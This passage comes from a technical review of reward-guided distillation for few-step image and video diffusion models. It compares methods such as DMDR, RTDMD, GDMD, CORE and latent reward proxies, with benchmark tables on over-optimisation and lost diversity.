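When the reward pushes the student towards images that the teacher rarely makes, the two models' scores differ more, and the matching gradient pushes the student back towards the teacher more strongly. But training adds the two gradients, so a larger reward gradient can still outweigh the matching gradient. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that matching confines the student to images the teacher could plausibly have made is therefore too strong.

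### Training in sequence or together

Jiang and colleagues found that reward training after distillation made SD3-Medium's DPG-Bench score collapse. In that experiment, they distilled the model for 1,000 iterations, then continued in three branches: distillation only, reward training only (ReFL on HPSv2.1), or both.

The reward-only student reached the highest training reward, but its test reward stalled. The student trained with both losses rose well above the distillation-only student in test reward, and its DPG-Bench score kept improving.

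The stalled test reward and the collapse in DPG-Bench are separate failures. HPSv2.1 supplied both the training and the test reward, so errors in that model don't explain the gap between the two. The gains in training reward may not have carried over to new prompts, or to finished images, since ReFL scores single-jump predictions instead. The fall in DPG-Bench is the clearer sign of over-optimisation, because that benchmark was not used as a training reward.

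The comparison is somewhat unfair to sequential training, because the reward-only student had reached a higher training reward. A fairer test would compare the two students at equal training reward.

*Flash-DMD* found a much smaller difference. Its first stage uses distribution matching for the high-noise steps and a discriminator that sees decoded pixels for the low-noise step. This took 2.1 percent of DMD2's training cost, counted as batch size times iterations, and gave higher scores on four preference models. The table compares its second stage, which alternates reward and distillation updates, with reward training alone from the same starting point:

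| Second-stage training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.2322 | 0.2960 | 12.67 |
| Reward only | 0.980 | 0.2345 | 0.2882 | 12.69 |
| Five reward updates per distillation update | 0.981 | 0.2345 | 0.2904 | 12.76 |

Reward training alone lowered HPSv2 by 0.0078, and alternating reward and distillation updates lowered it by 0.0056, so the distillation updates prevented a little over a quarter of the drop. Neither student collapsed, but the runs were short (2,000 iterations on one GPU) and the latent reward acted only on the high-noise steps. The distillation loss matters less when the reward has a weaker effect on training.

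A third option is to tune the slow teacher on the reward and then distil it. Jiang and colleagues compared this with joint training:

| Training | HPSv2.1 | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Slow model tuned on the reward | 31.06 | 86.43 |
| The same model, then distilled | 30.42 | 85.92 |
| Few-step student, reward and distillation together | 31.42 | 86.08 |

Distilling the tuned teacher lost part of what reward training had gained. Joint training scored a point higher on HPSv2.1, the training reward, but its lead on DPG-Bench was only 0.16. Even the one-point lead is uncertain, because two tables in the same paper give HPSv2.1 scores that differ by as much as 1.25 points for what appear to be the same settings.

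Joint training also held up on benchmarks that supplied no reward. The four-step students below trained on HPSv2.1 and a version of CLIP:

| Base model | DPG-Bench, teacher | DPG-Bench, student | GenEval, teacher | GenEval, student | GenEval position, teacher | GenEval position, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 74.65 | 76.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SD3-Medium | 84.08 | 85.30 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
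| SD3.5-Large | 84.12 | 85.33 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

All three students beat their teachers on both totals, which is better evidence of real improvement than a higher preference score. But all three got worse at placing objects in the requested positions, and two got worse at counting.

Jiang and colleagues present images from Z-Image-Turbo, a released image generator whose developers distilled it with Decoupled DMD and DMDR, the joint method described here. When Huang and colleagues ran it in four steps, it scored higher than the undistilled Z-Image on PickScore (22.80 against 22.21) and GenEval (0.756 against 0.656), but lower on CLIPScore (0.276 against 0.284). These scores show that the combined recipe works at scale, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the anchor.

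### Using the reward to weight distillation updates

Jiang and colleagues' first stage uses reward weighting, a gentler approach that can't move a student past its teacher. In their test, it raised the test reward faster than plain distillation before the gains levelled off. Switching to the joint loss raised the reward past that plateau and gave the highest DPG-Bench score.

Xiu and Li derive what the weighting does on average. Let $v_T$ and $v_q$ be the teacher's and student's average velocities at a noisy image $y$, and let $w$ be the reward weight. The average weighted update is:

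$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,(v_T - v_q)\mid y\right] = \mathbb{E}[w\mid y]\,\big(v_T(y) - v_q(y)\big)$$

The velocity difference is the same for every finished image that could have produced $y$. The weight therefore acts as a positive multiplier, which changes how fast the student moves at $y$ but not its direction.

The weights also differ little in practice. If the rewards in a batch run from 0.25 to 0.32, dividing each by the highest and taking the exponential gives the best image only about 1.24 times the weight of the worst. Reward-weighted matching is therefore hard to exploit. Xiu and Li note that also reweighting the samples that train the tracking model would make training settle away from the teacher. The tracking model would then have to learn a distribution different from the student's, which is harder.

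*GDMD* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward to reject distillation updates as well as to strengthen them. The method adds the teacher-minus-student correction to the student's image, decodes the result and scores the image before and after the correction. Training then moves the student towards the corrected image if the score rises and away from it if the score falls.

They designed this to avoid a conflict they had seen in DMDR. When they ran DMDR without an initial period of pure distillation, the images developed artefacts in the background and PickScore hardly improved, even though the distillation loss was on throughout. Early in training, the gradient from that loss is as unreliable as the reward, so the loss offers little protection until the student can make reasonable images.

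Dong and colleagues also compared several ways of adding the reward to a four-step student of SD3-Medium. CLIPScore and HPS were the training rewards:

| Training | CLIPScore | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.2861 | 0.2891 | 21.62 | 0.970 |
| Distillation and ReFL | 0.2901 | 0.2931 | 21.65 | 1.012 |
| Distillation and GRPO | 0.2929 | 0.2963 | 22.36 | 1.133 |
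| GDMD | 0.2930 | 0.3076 | 22.46 | 1.270 |

Here joint training with ReFL barely changed PickScore. Jiang and colleagues had found that ReFL was the best of three algorithms overall, and their student reached a PickScore of 22.49, compared with 21.77 for DMD2. The size of the benefit seems to depend on implementation details that neither group has isolated.

People who also judged these students' images for quality preferred GDMD's to the DMDR reproduction's 62.7 percent of the time, and to the plain distilled student's 64.6 percent of the time. These figures are close, so the DMDR reproduction may have looked little better than plain distillation, although the study didn't compare those two directly.

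### Sending the reward to every step

Huang and colleagues keep a direct reward term. Their method, RTDMD, uses the hybrid gradient described earlier to apply it at every step. On SD3-Medium, a four-step student trained with HPSv2 and CLIPScore as rewards beat its teacher on both. It also beat the teacher on three scores not used in training, including ImageReward (1.302 against 1.076) and PickScore (22.86 against 22.32).

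Their ablation on SD3.5-Medium, with CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 as the rewards, shows which parts helped:

| Second-stage reward training | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2822 | 22.51 | 0.2942 |
| Ordinary GRPO on the noisy steps | 0.2759 | 23.31 | 0.3268 |
| GRPO with shared noise at one step | 0.2839 | 23.45 | 0.3459 |
| The same, plus backpropagation through the last step | 0.2843 | 23.57 | 0.3456 |

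Ordinary GRPO lowered CLIPScore even though it was one of the rewards. Sharing noise between runs fixed the drop and greatly improved HPSv2. Backpropagating through the last step, which makes the gradient a hybrid, added little.

Improving the anchor had a larger effect. The network that tracks the student falls behind when the student changes quickly, so Huang and colleagues added a loss that makes its predictions at neighbouring noise levels agree. With the best setting, the final PickScore rose from 22.01 to 23.57. All three scores in this ablation were training rewards, so the gain shows more effective optimisation but not necessarily better images.

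The results for FLUX.2 allow a stricter check. The training rewards were HPSv2, CLIPScore, PickScore and GenEval. GenEval2 is a newer benchmark of the same kind as GenEval, and the last column measures how accurately the model writes text in images. All three models below use four steps:

| Model | HPSv2 | GenEval | GenEval2 | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 4B | 0.289 | 0.772 | 0.240 | 0.638 |
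| FLUX.2 9B | 0.299 | 0.781 | 0.357 | 0.757 |
| FLUX.2 4B with RTDMD | 0.352 | 0.905 | 0.276 | 0.686 |

RTDMD improved the 4B model on every measure shown, including the two it was not trained on. The tuned 4B model beats the 9B model by 0.12 on GenEval but trails it by 0.08 on GenEval2. Training on GenEval made the smaller model look better than the larger one at a skill where it was still clearly behind.

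### Distribution matching as a reward

Joint training adds two quite different signals, a difference of scores and a reward for a finished image. *R_dm* puts them on the same footing by rewriting distribution matching as a reward. In a few-step student, each noisy step follows a Gaussian with mean $\alpha_{t-1}G_\theta(x_t)$ and variance $\sigma_{t-1}^2$. The gradient of its log-probability is:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t) = \frac{x_{t-1} - \alpha_{t-1}G_\theta(x_t)}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}\,\alpha_{t-1}\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x_t)$$

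Now define a reward for each element of the latent, where $x_{t'}$ is the student's output with fresh noise added:

$$R_{\mathrm{dm}} = \frac{s_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t'}) - s_{\text{student}}(x_{t'})}{x_{t-1} - \alpha_{t-1}G_\theta(x_t)}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2}{\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Multiplying the two leaves only $(s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{student}})\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x_t)$, the ordinary distribution matching update. Distillation thus becomes a policy-gradient method and can use tools such as GRPO's within-group comparison.

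A student can keep raising its HPSv2.1 score by exaggerating the features that score well, but the reward $R_{\mathrm{dm}}$ is zero once the student matches the teacher, and moving further brings no benefit. *R_dm* describes this property as an inherent safeguard against over-optimisation, but it covers only the matching term. Once training adds HPSv2.1, the optimum of the combined objective is no longer at the teacher, so the same trade-off arises as in any joint loss.

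The experiments still show some practical benefit. FID-SD in the table is an FID that compares the student's images with the teacher's, so a lower value means the student has stayed closer. The third student for each base model uses the new method:

| Base model | Four-step student | HPSv2.1 | FID | FID-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium | DMD2 | 26.64 | 27.28 | 16.51 |
| SD3-Medium | DMDR | 29.50 | 29.10 | 14.11 |
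| SD3-Medium | $R_{\mathrm{dm}}$ with rewards | 30.37 | 28.02 | 12.21 |
| SD3.5-Medium | DMD2 | 30.44 | 26.64 | 14.63 |
| SD3.5-Medium | DMDR | 30.83 | 26.05 | 16.73 |
| SD3.5-Medium | $R_{\mathrm{dm}}$ with rewards | 31.25 | 24.44 | 13.93 |

The new method scored higher than DMDR on the reward while staying closer to the teacher. Part of this comes from comparing the matching reward within groups. In a shorter run with HPSv2.1 as the added reward, turning off this comparison raised HPSv2.1 slightly, from 30.22 to 30.39, but worsened FID from 24.47 to 25.40.

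Another ablation examined the balance between the two terms. With a fixed reward weight, the target score was hard to raise steadily in both DMDR and the new method, because the size of the matching term changes during training. The researchers fixed this by scaling the reward with the matching term's changing coefficient. The weight set in a training script is therefore not a stable measure of how strongly the matching term restrains the reward.

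### What a point of reward costs

The anchor sets an exchange rate between reward and closeness to the teacher. In the reward-tilted distribution derived earlier, raising the reward weight $\beta$ increases both the mean reward and the divergence $D$ from the teacher. The two are linked by:

$$\frac{dD}{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]} = \beta$$

At $\beta = 2$, a one-point gain in the student's reward outweighs an increase in divergence of up to two units. The formula does not distinguish true improvements from overrated artefacts, so the two count equally when they raise the reward by the same amount.

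The exchange rate also shows how far an anchor can postpone the damage. Suppose the reference model makes a good image with probability $p_g$ and an artefact with probability $p_a$, and their rewards are $r_g$ and $r_a$, with the artefact scoring higher. The artefact becomes the more common of the two when:

$$\beta > \frac{\log(p_g/p_a)}{r_a - r_g}$$

In the three-outcome example, the teacher makes attractive images 90 times as often as artefacts, and the artefact's reward is 2 points higher. The limit on the reward weight is therefore $\log(90)/2$, or about 2.25. If the reference is the flawed student, which makes attractive images only nine times as often as artefacts, the limit falls to 1.10. The teacher is the better anchor because it allows about twice the reward weight. But the limit grows only with the logarithm of this ratio, so a teacher that made the artefact a thousand times less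 often would raise it only to 5.7.

Jiang and colleagues' sweep of the reward weight shows a similar limit in a real student. They trained SD3-Medium students on CLIP and HPSv2.1 together, always with the distillation loss on:

| Reward weight | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 33.36 | 28.84 | 21.01 | 5.57 | 82.44 |
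| 0.1 | 34.74 | 31.66 | 22.31 | 5.85 | 85.24 |
| 0.5 | 35.01 | 32.11 | 22.49 | 5.89 | 85.30 |
| 1 | 35.01 | 32.90 | 22.47 | 5.84 | 85.04 |
| 2 | 35.03 | 32.77 | 22.11 | 5.78 | 82.48 |

DPG-Bench scores hardly changed over a tenfold range of reward weights, so the distillation anchor does not require a precisely tuned weight. At a weight of 2, however, the score fell below the teacher's 84.08 and almost back to where joint training had started. The reward did not improve either, since CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 were about the same as at a weight of 1. On an ideal tilted distribution, the mean reward never falls as the weight grows, so part of this failure probably comes from optimisation breaking down.

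The four preference measures would barely have revealed the problem. At a weight of 2, all four were still far above their starting values, and CLIPScore was at its highest in the table. Two of them closely match the training rewards, and PickScore, like HPSv2.1, comes from a CLIP model. Many comparisons of joint methods rely mainly on scores like these.

Xiu and Li ran a harsher test, with a reward that measures only whether the image contains the right text. They varied the weight on the anchor, so a smaller number means a relatively stronger reward:

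| Anchor weight | Text reward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −1.50 |

Reducing the anchor weight from 1 to 0.1 greatly improved text accuracy with almost no loss of image quality. Reducing it further to 0.01 raised text accuracy by only 0.02 and ruined the images. The turning point is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.01, and the text reward did not reveal it.

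Even a working anchor doesn't protect every student equally. Xiu and Li retrained RTDMD and TDM-R1, which both match the teacher's distribution, from the same four-step student of SD3.5-Medium. Their own method, SPM, also matches the teacher. It adds fresh noise to finished images, which gives a noisy input that several different images could have produced. Comparing the rewards of those images shows in which direction a step should move, without a reward gradient or a surrogate. DeQA in the table is a model that rates image quality:

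| Reward | Method | Task reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Starting student | 0.69 | 4.16 | 1.09 |
| GenEval | RTDMD | 0.77 | 4.15 | 0.97 |
| GenEval | TDM-R1 | 0.86 | 3.52 | 0.86 |
| GenEval | SPM | 0.94 | 4.09 | 1.07 |
| Text accuracy | Starting student | 0.59 | 4.16 | 1.09 |
| Text accuracy | RTDMD | 0.92 | 3.54 | 0.74 |
| Text accuracy | TDM-R1 | 0.95 | 4.10 | 1.10 |
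| Text accuracy | SPM | 0.96 | 4.21 | 1.14 |

Despite their anchors, TDM-R1 damaged the images on one task and RTDMD damaged them on the other. The sample images show over-sharpened edges and broken objects from TDM-R1, and blurred scenes with little detail from RTDMD. Xiu and Li attribute TDM-R1's damage to errors in its surrogate reward, and point out that RTDMD can't train its last step on a non-differentiable reward. They ran the rival methods themselves, so the ranking may favour SPM. SPM's scores on GenEval also slipped slightly.

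When PickScore was the reward, all three methods improved both DeQA and ImageReward. A preference reward at least covers the look of the whole image, whereas with a text or counting reward, only the anchor preserves everything else. ImageReward may also have improved because it is similar to PickScore.

The teacher anchor can also miss part of the sampling run. SPM trains each step on finished images with noise added back, but during sampling a later step receives the output of an earlier one. Xiu and Li therefore add a loss that keeps the two kinds of input alike. Without this loss, the early steps drifted and ImageReward ended at 1.06 instead of 1.14, even with the anchor still on.

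### Is a distillation loss necessary?

Luo and colleagues' R0 has no distillation loss, but it still depends on a penalty for changing the pretrained weights. Its apparent conflict with the work above is therefore about which constraint to use.

A weight penalty is much simpler than distribution matching because it needs neither a teacher nor a tracking network during training. It is also cruder, because the size of a change in the weights does not reliably predict how much the images will change. Distribution matching measures the change in the images themselves, but it depends on a tracking network that may lag behind the student.

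The two sets of experiments also use different rewards. R0 combines preference and prompt-matching models that each cover much of what people want from an image, while Xiu and Li's worst collapse came from a reward that measured only text. A weak anchor may be enough with R0's rewards but fail badly with a text-only reward. Training R0 and DMDR from the same base model on the same rewards, with people judging the images at several reward weights, would show whether the distillation loss is worth the extra computation.

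## Does replacing or retraining the reward model help?

Training a student against a small latent reward model, and retraining that model as the student changes, can remove visible artefacts and keep the reward useful for longer. But retraining alone doesn't stop the student from exploiting the reward, and part of the benefit may come from optimising the reward less strongly. If the original reward model supplies the training labels, retraining also copies that model's errors into the latent one.

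### A latent proxy for the reward model

In their image experiments, Li and colleagues put a second network, a latent proxy, between the reward model (the expert) and the student. The student maximises the proxy's score, while the proxy keeps learning to rank images as the expert does. The proxy combines CLIP's text encoder with a new encoder that takes latents as input instead of decoded images.

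Each step of consistency distillation already provides three latents for a prompt $c$. These are the real image's latent $z_0$, the student's jump $z_1$, and the jump $z_2$ that the student's running-average copy makes from a neighbouring point. For each pair, the proxy's score $r_L$ and the expert's score $r_E$ each give a probability of preferring $z_i$ to $z_j$:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{r_L(z_i,c) - r_L(z_j,c)}{\tau_L}\right), \qquad Q_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{r_E(\mathcal{D}(z_i),c) - r_E(\mathcal{D}(z_j),c)}{\tau_E}\right)$$

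The temperatures $\tau_L$ and $\tau_E$ set how sharply a gap in score turns into a preference. The fitting loss adds up the divergence between the two sets of preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i<j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{ij}\,\|\,Q_{ij}\big)\right]$$

Suppose the expert scores one image 0.8 points above another and $\tau_E = 1$. This gives the first image a 0.69 probability of being preferred, and training adjusts the proxy's scores until they give the same probability. No gradient passes through the expert or the decoder, which saves memory and allows non-differentiable experts.

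The table compares four-step students trained directly on each expert with students trained through a proxy. The HPSv2.1 scores are means over the four prompt styles.

| Expert | FID, direct | FID, proxy | HPSv2.1, direct | HPSv2.1, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 42.69 | 17.20 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| HPSv2.1 | 25.11 | 17.52 | 34.0 | 28.2 |
| PickScore | 22.02 | 16.27 | 29.1 | 24.0 |

The plain student had an FID of 19.05 and an HPSv2.1 score of 20.2, and every proxy student beat it on both measures. With ImageReward as the expert, the fine noise disappeared from the sample images. Extra sampling steps also no longer made the images worse, as FID fell from 17.57 with two steps to 17.20 with four, whereas with direct training it had risen by more than ten points.

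The proxy also lost much of the reward gain. On anime prompts, for example, the ImageReward student's HPSv2.1 score fell from 30.26 to 26.84. Relative to the plain student, the proxy kept 58 percent of the mean HPSv2.1 gain when the expert was ImageReward or HPSv2.1, and 43 percent when it was PickScore.

### Less exploitation or less optimisation?

A student trained directly on ImageReward with a smaller weight, or for fewer steps, might have looked just as good. The fitting loss itself can reduce the pressure on the student. If the proxy fits perfectly, $P_{ij} = Q_{ij}$ for every pair, which requires:

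$$r_L = \frac{\tau_L}{\tau_E}\, r_E + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The student then trains on the expert's reward multiplied by $\tau_L/\tau_E$. If the expert's temperature is twice the proxy's, for instance, using a perfect proxy has the same effect as halving the reward weight $\beta$.

The FID scores suggest that the proxy did more than this. Li and colleagues' CLIPScore student, trained without a proxy, had a mean HPSv2.1 score of 27.5 and an FID of 19.22. The ImageReward student, trained through a proxy, had nearly the same HPSv2.1 score, 26.9, but a lower FID, 17.20. Neither student trained on HPSv2.1, but they trained on different rewards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

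FID may also be lower because the proxy acts partly as a discriminator. The fitting loss compares the student's outputs with a real image, and Li and colleagues point out that training can bias these comparisons in favour of the real image. A proxy fitted that way would improve FID directly.

A comparison at equal reward would settle the question. Researchers could train students directly on ImageReward at several weights, save checkpoints, and select those whose ImageReward score on new prompts matches that of the student trained on the proxy. People would then compare the two sets of images. If they saw no difference, the proxy would only have weakened the optimisation. HPSv2.1 can't replace ImageReward for this matching because it failed to detect the noise that ImageReward caused.

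*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this comparison. Its method, LaSRO, tunes an already distilled student model using a surrogate reward model. The surrogate reuses the encoder of a pretrained diffusion model and learns from pairs of latents ranked by the target reward. It trains on the outputs of both sampling steps, first alone and then in alternation with the student.

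The main student was a two-step consistency model distilled from SSD-1B, a smaller version of SDXL. LaSRO raised its ImageReward score from 0.781 to 0.998, while the best of three other reinforcement-learning methods reached 0.836. With a single step, the score rose from 0.609 to 0.946. Training took about 480 H100 GPU-hours, a fifth of which went to preparing the surrogate.

Jia and colleagues also plotted FID against ImageReward for checkpoints saved after 1,000 to 5,000 updates. LaSRO had the best trade-off of the four methods. The plot doesn't include a student trained on ImageReward's own gradient, so it doesn't show that a surrogate is safer than the original reward model.

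They tried ImageReward's own gradient in a separate ablation, and it worked less well than the surrogate's. This is evidence against the idea that a surrogate merely optimises less. The surrogate may work better because it learns from rankings of whole images, so it may not copy the steep local gradients that Kim and Sim blame for reward hacking.

The same ablation weakens the case that the proxy prevents noise. Training directly on ImageReward produced no high-frequency noise, which Jia and colleagues attribute to applying the reward after distillation instead of during it. The noise in the earlier experiments therefore depended on the training method as well as on ImageReward.

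LaSRO also restrains optimisation by including the original consistency loss in its training loss. In addition, it caps the normalised reward so that unusually high-scoring images contribute no gradient. The cap moves with the student's recent scores, so it limits individual updates but not the final score. When Jia and colleagues applied LaSRO to SDXL-Turbo, a model distilled with an adversarial loss, they couldn't keep that loss because they had no access to the discriminator. They cut the learning rate by a factor of 300 to limit over-optimisation.

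### The same reward with different side effects

For video, a latent reward is attractive mainly because it needs less memory. According to Ding and colleagues, backpropagating through PickScore or HPSv2 for one video takes more than 90 gigabytes. Their latent reward model takes 26 megabytes and has about 763,000 parameters rather than 632 million. It trains alongside the student and learns to predict the original score itself by minimising the squared error on real and generated videos.

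They compared this latent reward with DDPO, a policy-gradient method that uses the original reward's value directly. All the students below take four steps, and the last three trained on PickScore:

| Training | PickScore | VBench quality | Fit to prompt | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching only | – | 80.95 | 76.61 | 80.08 |
| With DDPO | 0.207 | 82.99 | 77.26 | 81.84 |
| With latent reward | 0.207 | 84.01 | 72.51 | 81.71 |
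| With latent reward and consistency loss | 0.210 | 83.49 | 77.90 | 82.37 |

The second and third students reached the same PickScore, but the one trained on the latent reward followed prompts much less closely. On short prompts such as "a bus", it scored 60.04 for prompt fit, compared with 76.67 for the student without a reward. Adding the consistency loss restored the fit on long prompts.

One explanation is that such a small network learned how PickScore depends on an image's appearance better than how it depends on the text. But a small network doesn't always have this problem. With HPSv2 as the reward, the latent-reward student scored slightly higher than the DDPO student on both the reward and fit to the prompt.

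### Errors that retraining passes on

The latent model's score is $q + e_E + e_L$, where $q$ is true quality, $e_E$ is the expert's error and $e_L$ is the latent model's error in copying the expert. Retraining the latent model on the student's latest outputs reduces $e_L$ for outputs like those the student currently produces, but it doesn't change $e_E$, because the expert supplies the labels.

A perfect copy therefore does not protect the student from the expert's mistakes. In the three-outcome example, a latent model that copied the faulty reward exactly would leave the student's share of artefacts unchanged. Protection has to come from what the copy leaves out, from weaker optimisation pressure, or from an anchor.

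Ding and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they used VBench's dynamic degree as the expert. The score rose to 0.97, above the training videos' average of 0.75, while the generated videos developed a flowing noise that counted as motion. They report that over-optimisation sometimes began within a few hundred iterations, and suspect that small batches sped it up. They think lowering the learning rate or the reward weight slows training but does not solve the underlying problem.

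They therefore used HPSv2 and PickScore for their main students. With HPSv2, the VBench total rose to 82.57, more than two points above the teacher's. But people preferred the student's videos to the teacher's in only 51.1 percent of comparisons, even though they chose the student for visual quality 58.4 percent of the time. The student's videos also moved less, with a dynamic degree of 81.67 against the teacher's 99.44.

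### Freezing or updating the surrogate

For rewards with no usable gradient, such as GenEval and text accuracy, *TDM-R1* builds its surrogate reward from a second diffusion model. An intermediate image gets a high reward if this model assigns it a higher likelihood than a slowly updated copy of itself does. To train the surrogate, the method generates a group of images for each prompt, splits them into those above and below the group's average reward, and gives more weight to images further from the average.

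The student and surrogate train together, with distribution matching as the anchor. When the researchers instead used a frozen surrogate trained in advance, text accuracy rose more slowly and ended lower. They suggest this happened because the frozen surrogate had learned from images unlike the student's. The ablation by Jia and colleagues also favoured continued updates.

Higher text accuracy shows that optimisation became more effective, not that hacking became less likely. The scores that played no part in training are more informative. These results are for SD3.5-Medium:

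| Model | Evaluations | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Student before reward training | 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.99 | 22.36 |
| Student trained on GenEval | 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 1.11 | 22.39 |
| Student trained on text accuracy | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 4.11 | 1.09 | 22.62 |

Each student improved greatly on its own reward without getting worse on the others, and training on one skill slightly improved the other. But Xiu and Li's own run of TDM-R1 on GenEval damaged the images. An updated surrogate can therefore work well, but its safety seems to depend on the settings.

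### Retraining without a sufficient anchor

When Su and colleagues froze a latent reward model, the generator moved away from real videos within a few hundred updates. A better reward model delayed the failure. They built reward models on features from four layers of Wan2.1, their undistilled video generator, and counted the updates before dynamic degree fell below 30:

| Layer | Updates before motion collapsed | Correlation with image quality | Accuracy on preference pairs |
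|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

The correlation column, which uses generated videos, ranks the four models in the same order as the number of updates they lasted. Accuracy gives a different order, since layer 16 was more accurate than layer 4 but failed sooner. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to how long a reward model will last.

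They then retrained the reward model on the generator's latest videos, while still pushing every video towards a fixed score of 0.9. This helped at first, raising dynamic degree from 68.06 to 89.67. But by step 750 dynamic degree had fallen to 19.44, so most of the videos hardly moved. Consistency scores improved over the same period, as expected for stiller videos.

### Using real videos as the target

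CORE, the method that Su and colleagues propose, takes its labels from preferences between real videos instead of copying an expert's scores. For each prompt there is a good real video $x^+$ and a poor one $x^-$, and the generator adds a video $\hat{x}$. All three carry the same amount of noise. With $\ell$ for the reward model's raw score, its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(\hat{x})\big)\right] - 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(x^-)\big)\right]$$

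The first term ranks the good real video above the generated one. On its own, it could train the reward model to detect harmless signs that a video is generated. The second term ranks the good real video above the poor one, so the reward model also has to measure quality.

The reward model gets ten updates, each with a newly generated video, before every update to the generator. The generator then minimises:

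$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\; \ell(x^+) - \ell(\hat{x})\big)\right] + \lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - e^{-\|z(\hat{x}) - z(x^+)\|^2/2s^2}\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{fm}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}$$

The first term, a relative target, raises the generated video's score only until it matches the real video's, which had already happened in 44 percent of generator updates. The second term, a feature anchor, pulls the reward model's internal features $z$ for the two videos together, and $s$ sets the distance over which it acts. The last term is the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos.

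The relative target stopped the loss of motion. From the same starting checkpoint, 100 updates with the fixed target left dynamic degree at 56.94, while the relative target kept it at 69.44. Adding the feature anchor raised dynamic degree by another 12 to 15 points.

### What CORE improved and what it cost

CORE raised Wan2.1's VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92 and its prompt-fit score from 80.10 to 82.20. The next-best method in the comparison, a preference-training method called SIPO, had a total of 84.78. On VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark that also tests physics and control, the total rose from 56.3 to 58.03.

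The ablation shows the costs. Its last column averages the four measures shown with background consistency and smoothness:

| Model | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 before training | 68.06 | 67.91 | 60.34 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Fixed reward, step 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 | 64.17 | 96.92 | 80.60 |
| Retrained reward with fixed target, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 64.03 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
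| CORE, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

CORE's higher mean comes entirely from dynamic degree, which measures motion. The mean of the other five measures fell from 84.1 to 83.5. Image quality dropped by 3.5 points and subject consistency by almost the same amount.

Even these figures are uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists scores for every run and none matches the CORE row. The two runs that use the full method score 61.2 and 61.5 for image quality and 91.4 and 91.2 for subject consistency. Their means over the six measures are 81.0 and 81.4, no better than Wan2.1 before training.

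The paper reports two conflicting image-quality scores for the fixed reward at step 500, so it is unclear whether CORE improves on it. CORE's score of 64.40 is better than the 60.01 in the ablation but worse than the 67.07 in another table. The appendix roughly supports the lower figure. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from two separate runs. The evidence that CORE preserves motion is stronger, since the fixed reward eventually removed more than half of it.

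Subject consistency stayed at 0.98 for still videos but fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for moving ones. Su and colleagues attribute this drop to larger movements copied from the real videos. Image quality fell even for still videos, from 70.4 to 66.2, so motion can't explain the whole decline. They suspect that the generator was picking up the look of the 480p training videos. If so, better real videos might reduce the decline, but updating the reward model more often would not.

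## Does reward-guided distillation reduce diversity?

Yes, but distillation alone accounts for most of the lost variety in the most direct measurements, and adding a moderate reward removes only a little more. Increasing the reward weight further removes much more variety and barely raises the score.

### Two kinds of lost variety

A generator can lose variety in two ways. It may draw almost the same picture every time it gets the same prompt, or it may use the same face, lighting or camera angle for different prompts. For any numerical feature $\phi$ of an image, such as its brightness, the total variance splits into these two parts, where $c$ is the prompt:

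$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(\phi\mid c)\big]}_{\text{within a prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid c]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

Either part can shrink while the other stays the same. Neither loss is visible in a single image, because a good portrait looks just as good even if the model would produce the same one from every noise sample. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models trained with GRPO drift towards similar faces and camera angles.

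LPIPS diversity measures only the variety within prompts. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to at least one generated image. It is usually computed over all classes or prompts together, so it doesn't separate a loss of variety within prompts from a loss across them.

### Distillation or reward?

Jiang and colleagues measured LPIPS diversity for several versions of SD3-Medium:

| Model | HPSv2.1 | LPIPS diversity |
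|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 28.40 | 0.684 |
| Teacher tuned with ReFL | 32.07 | 0.560 |
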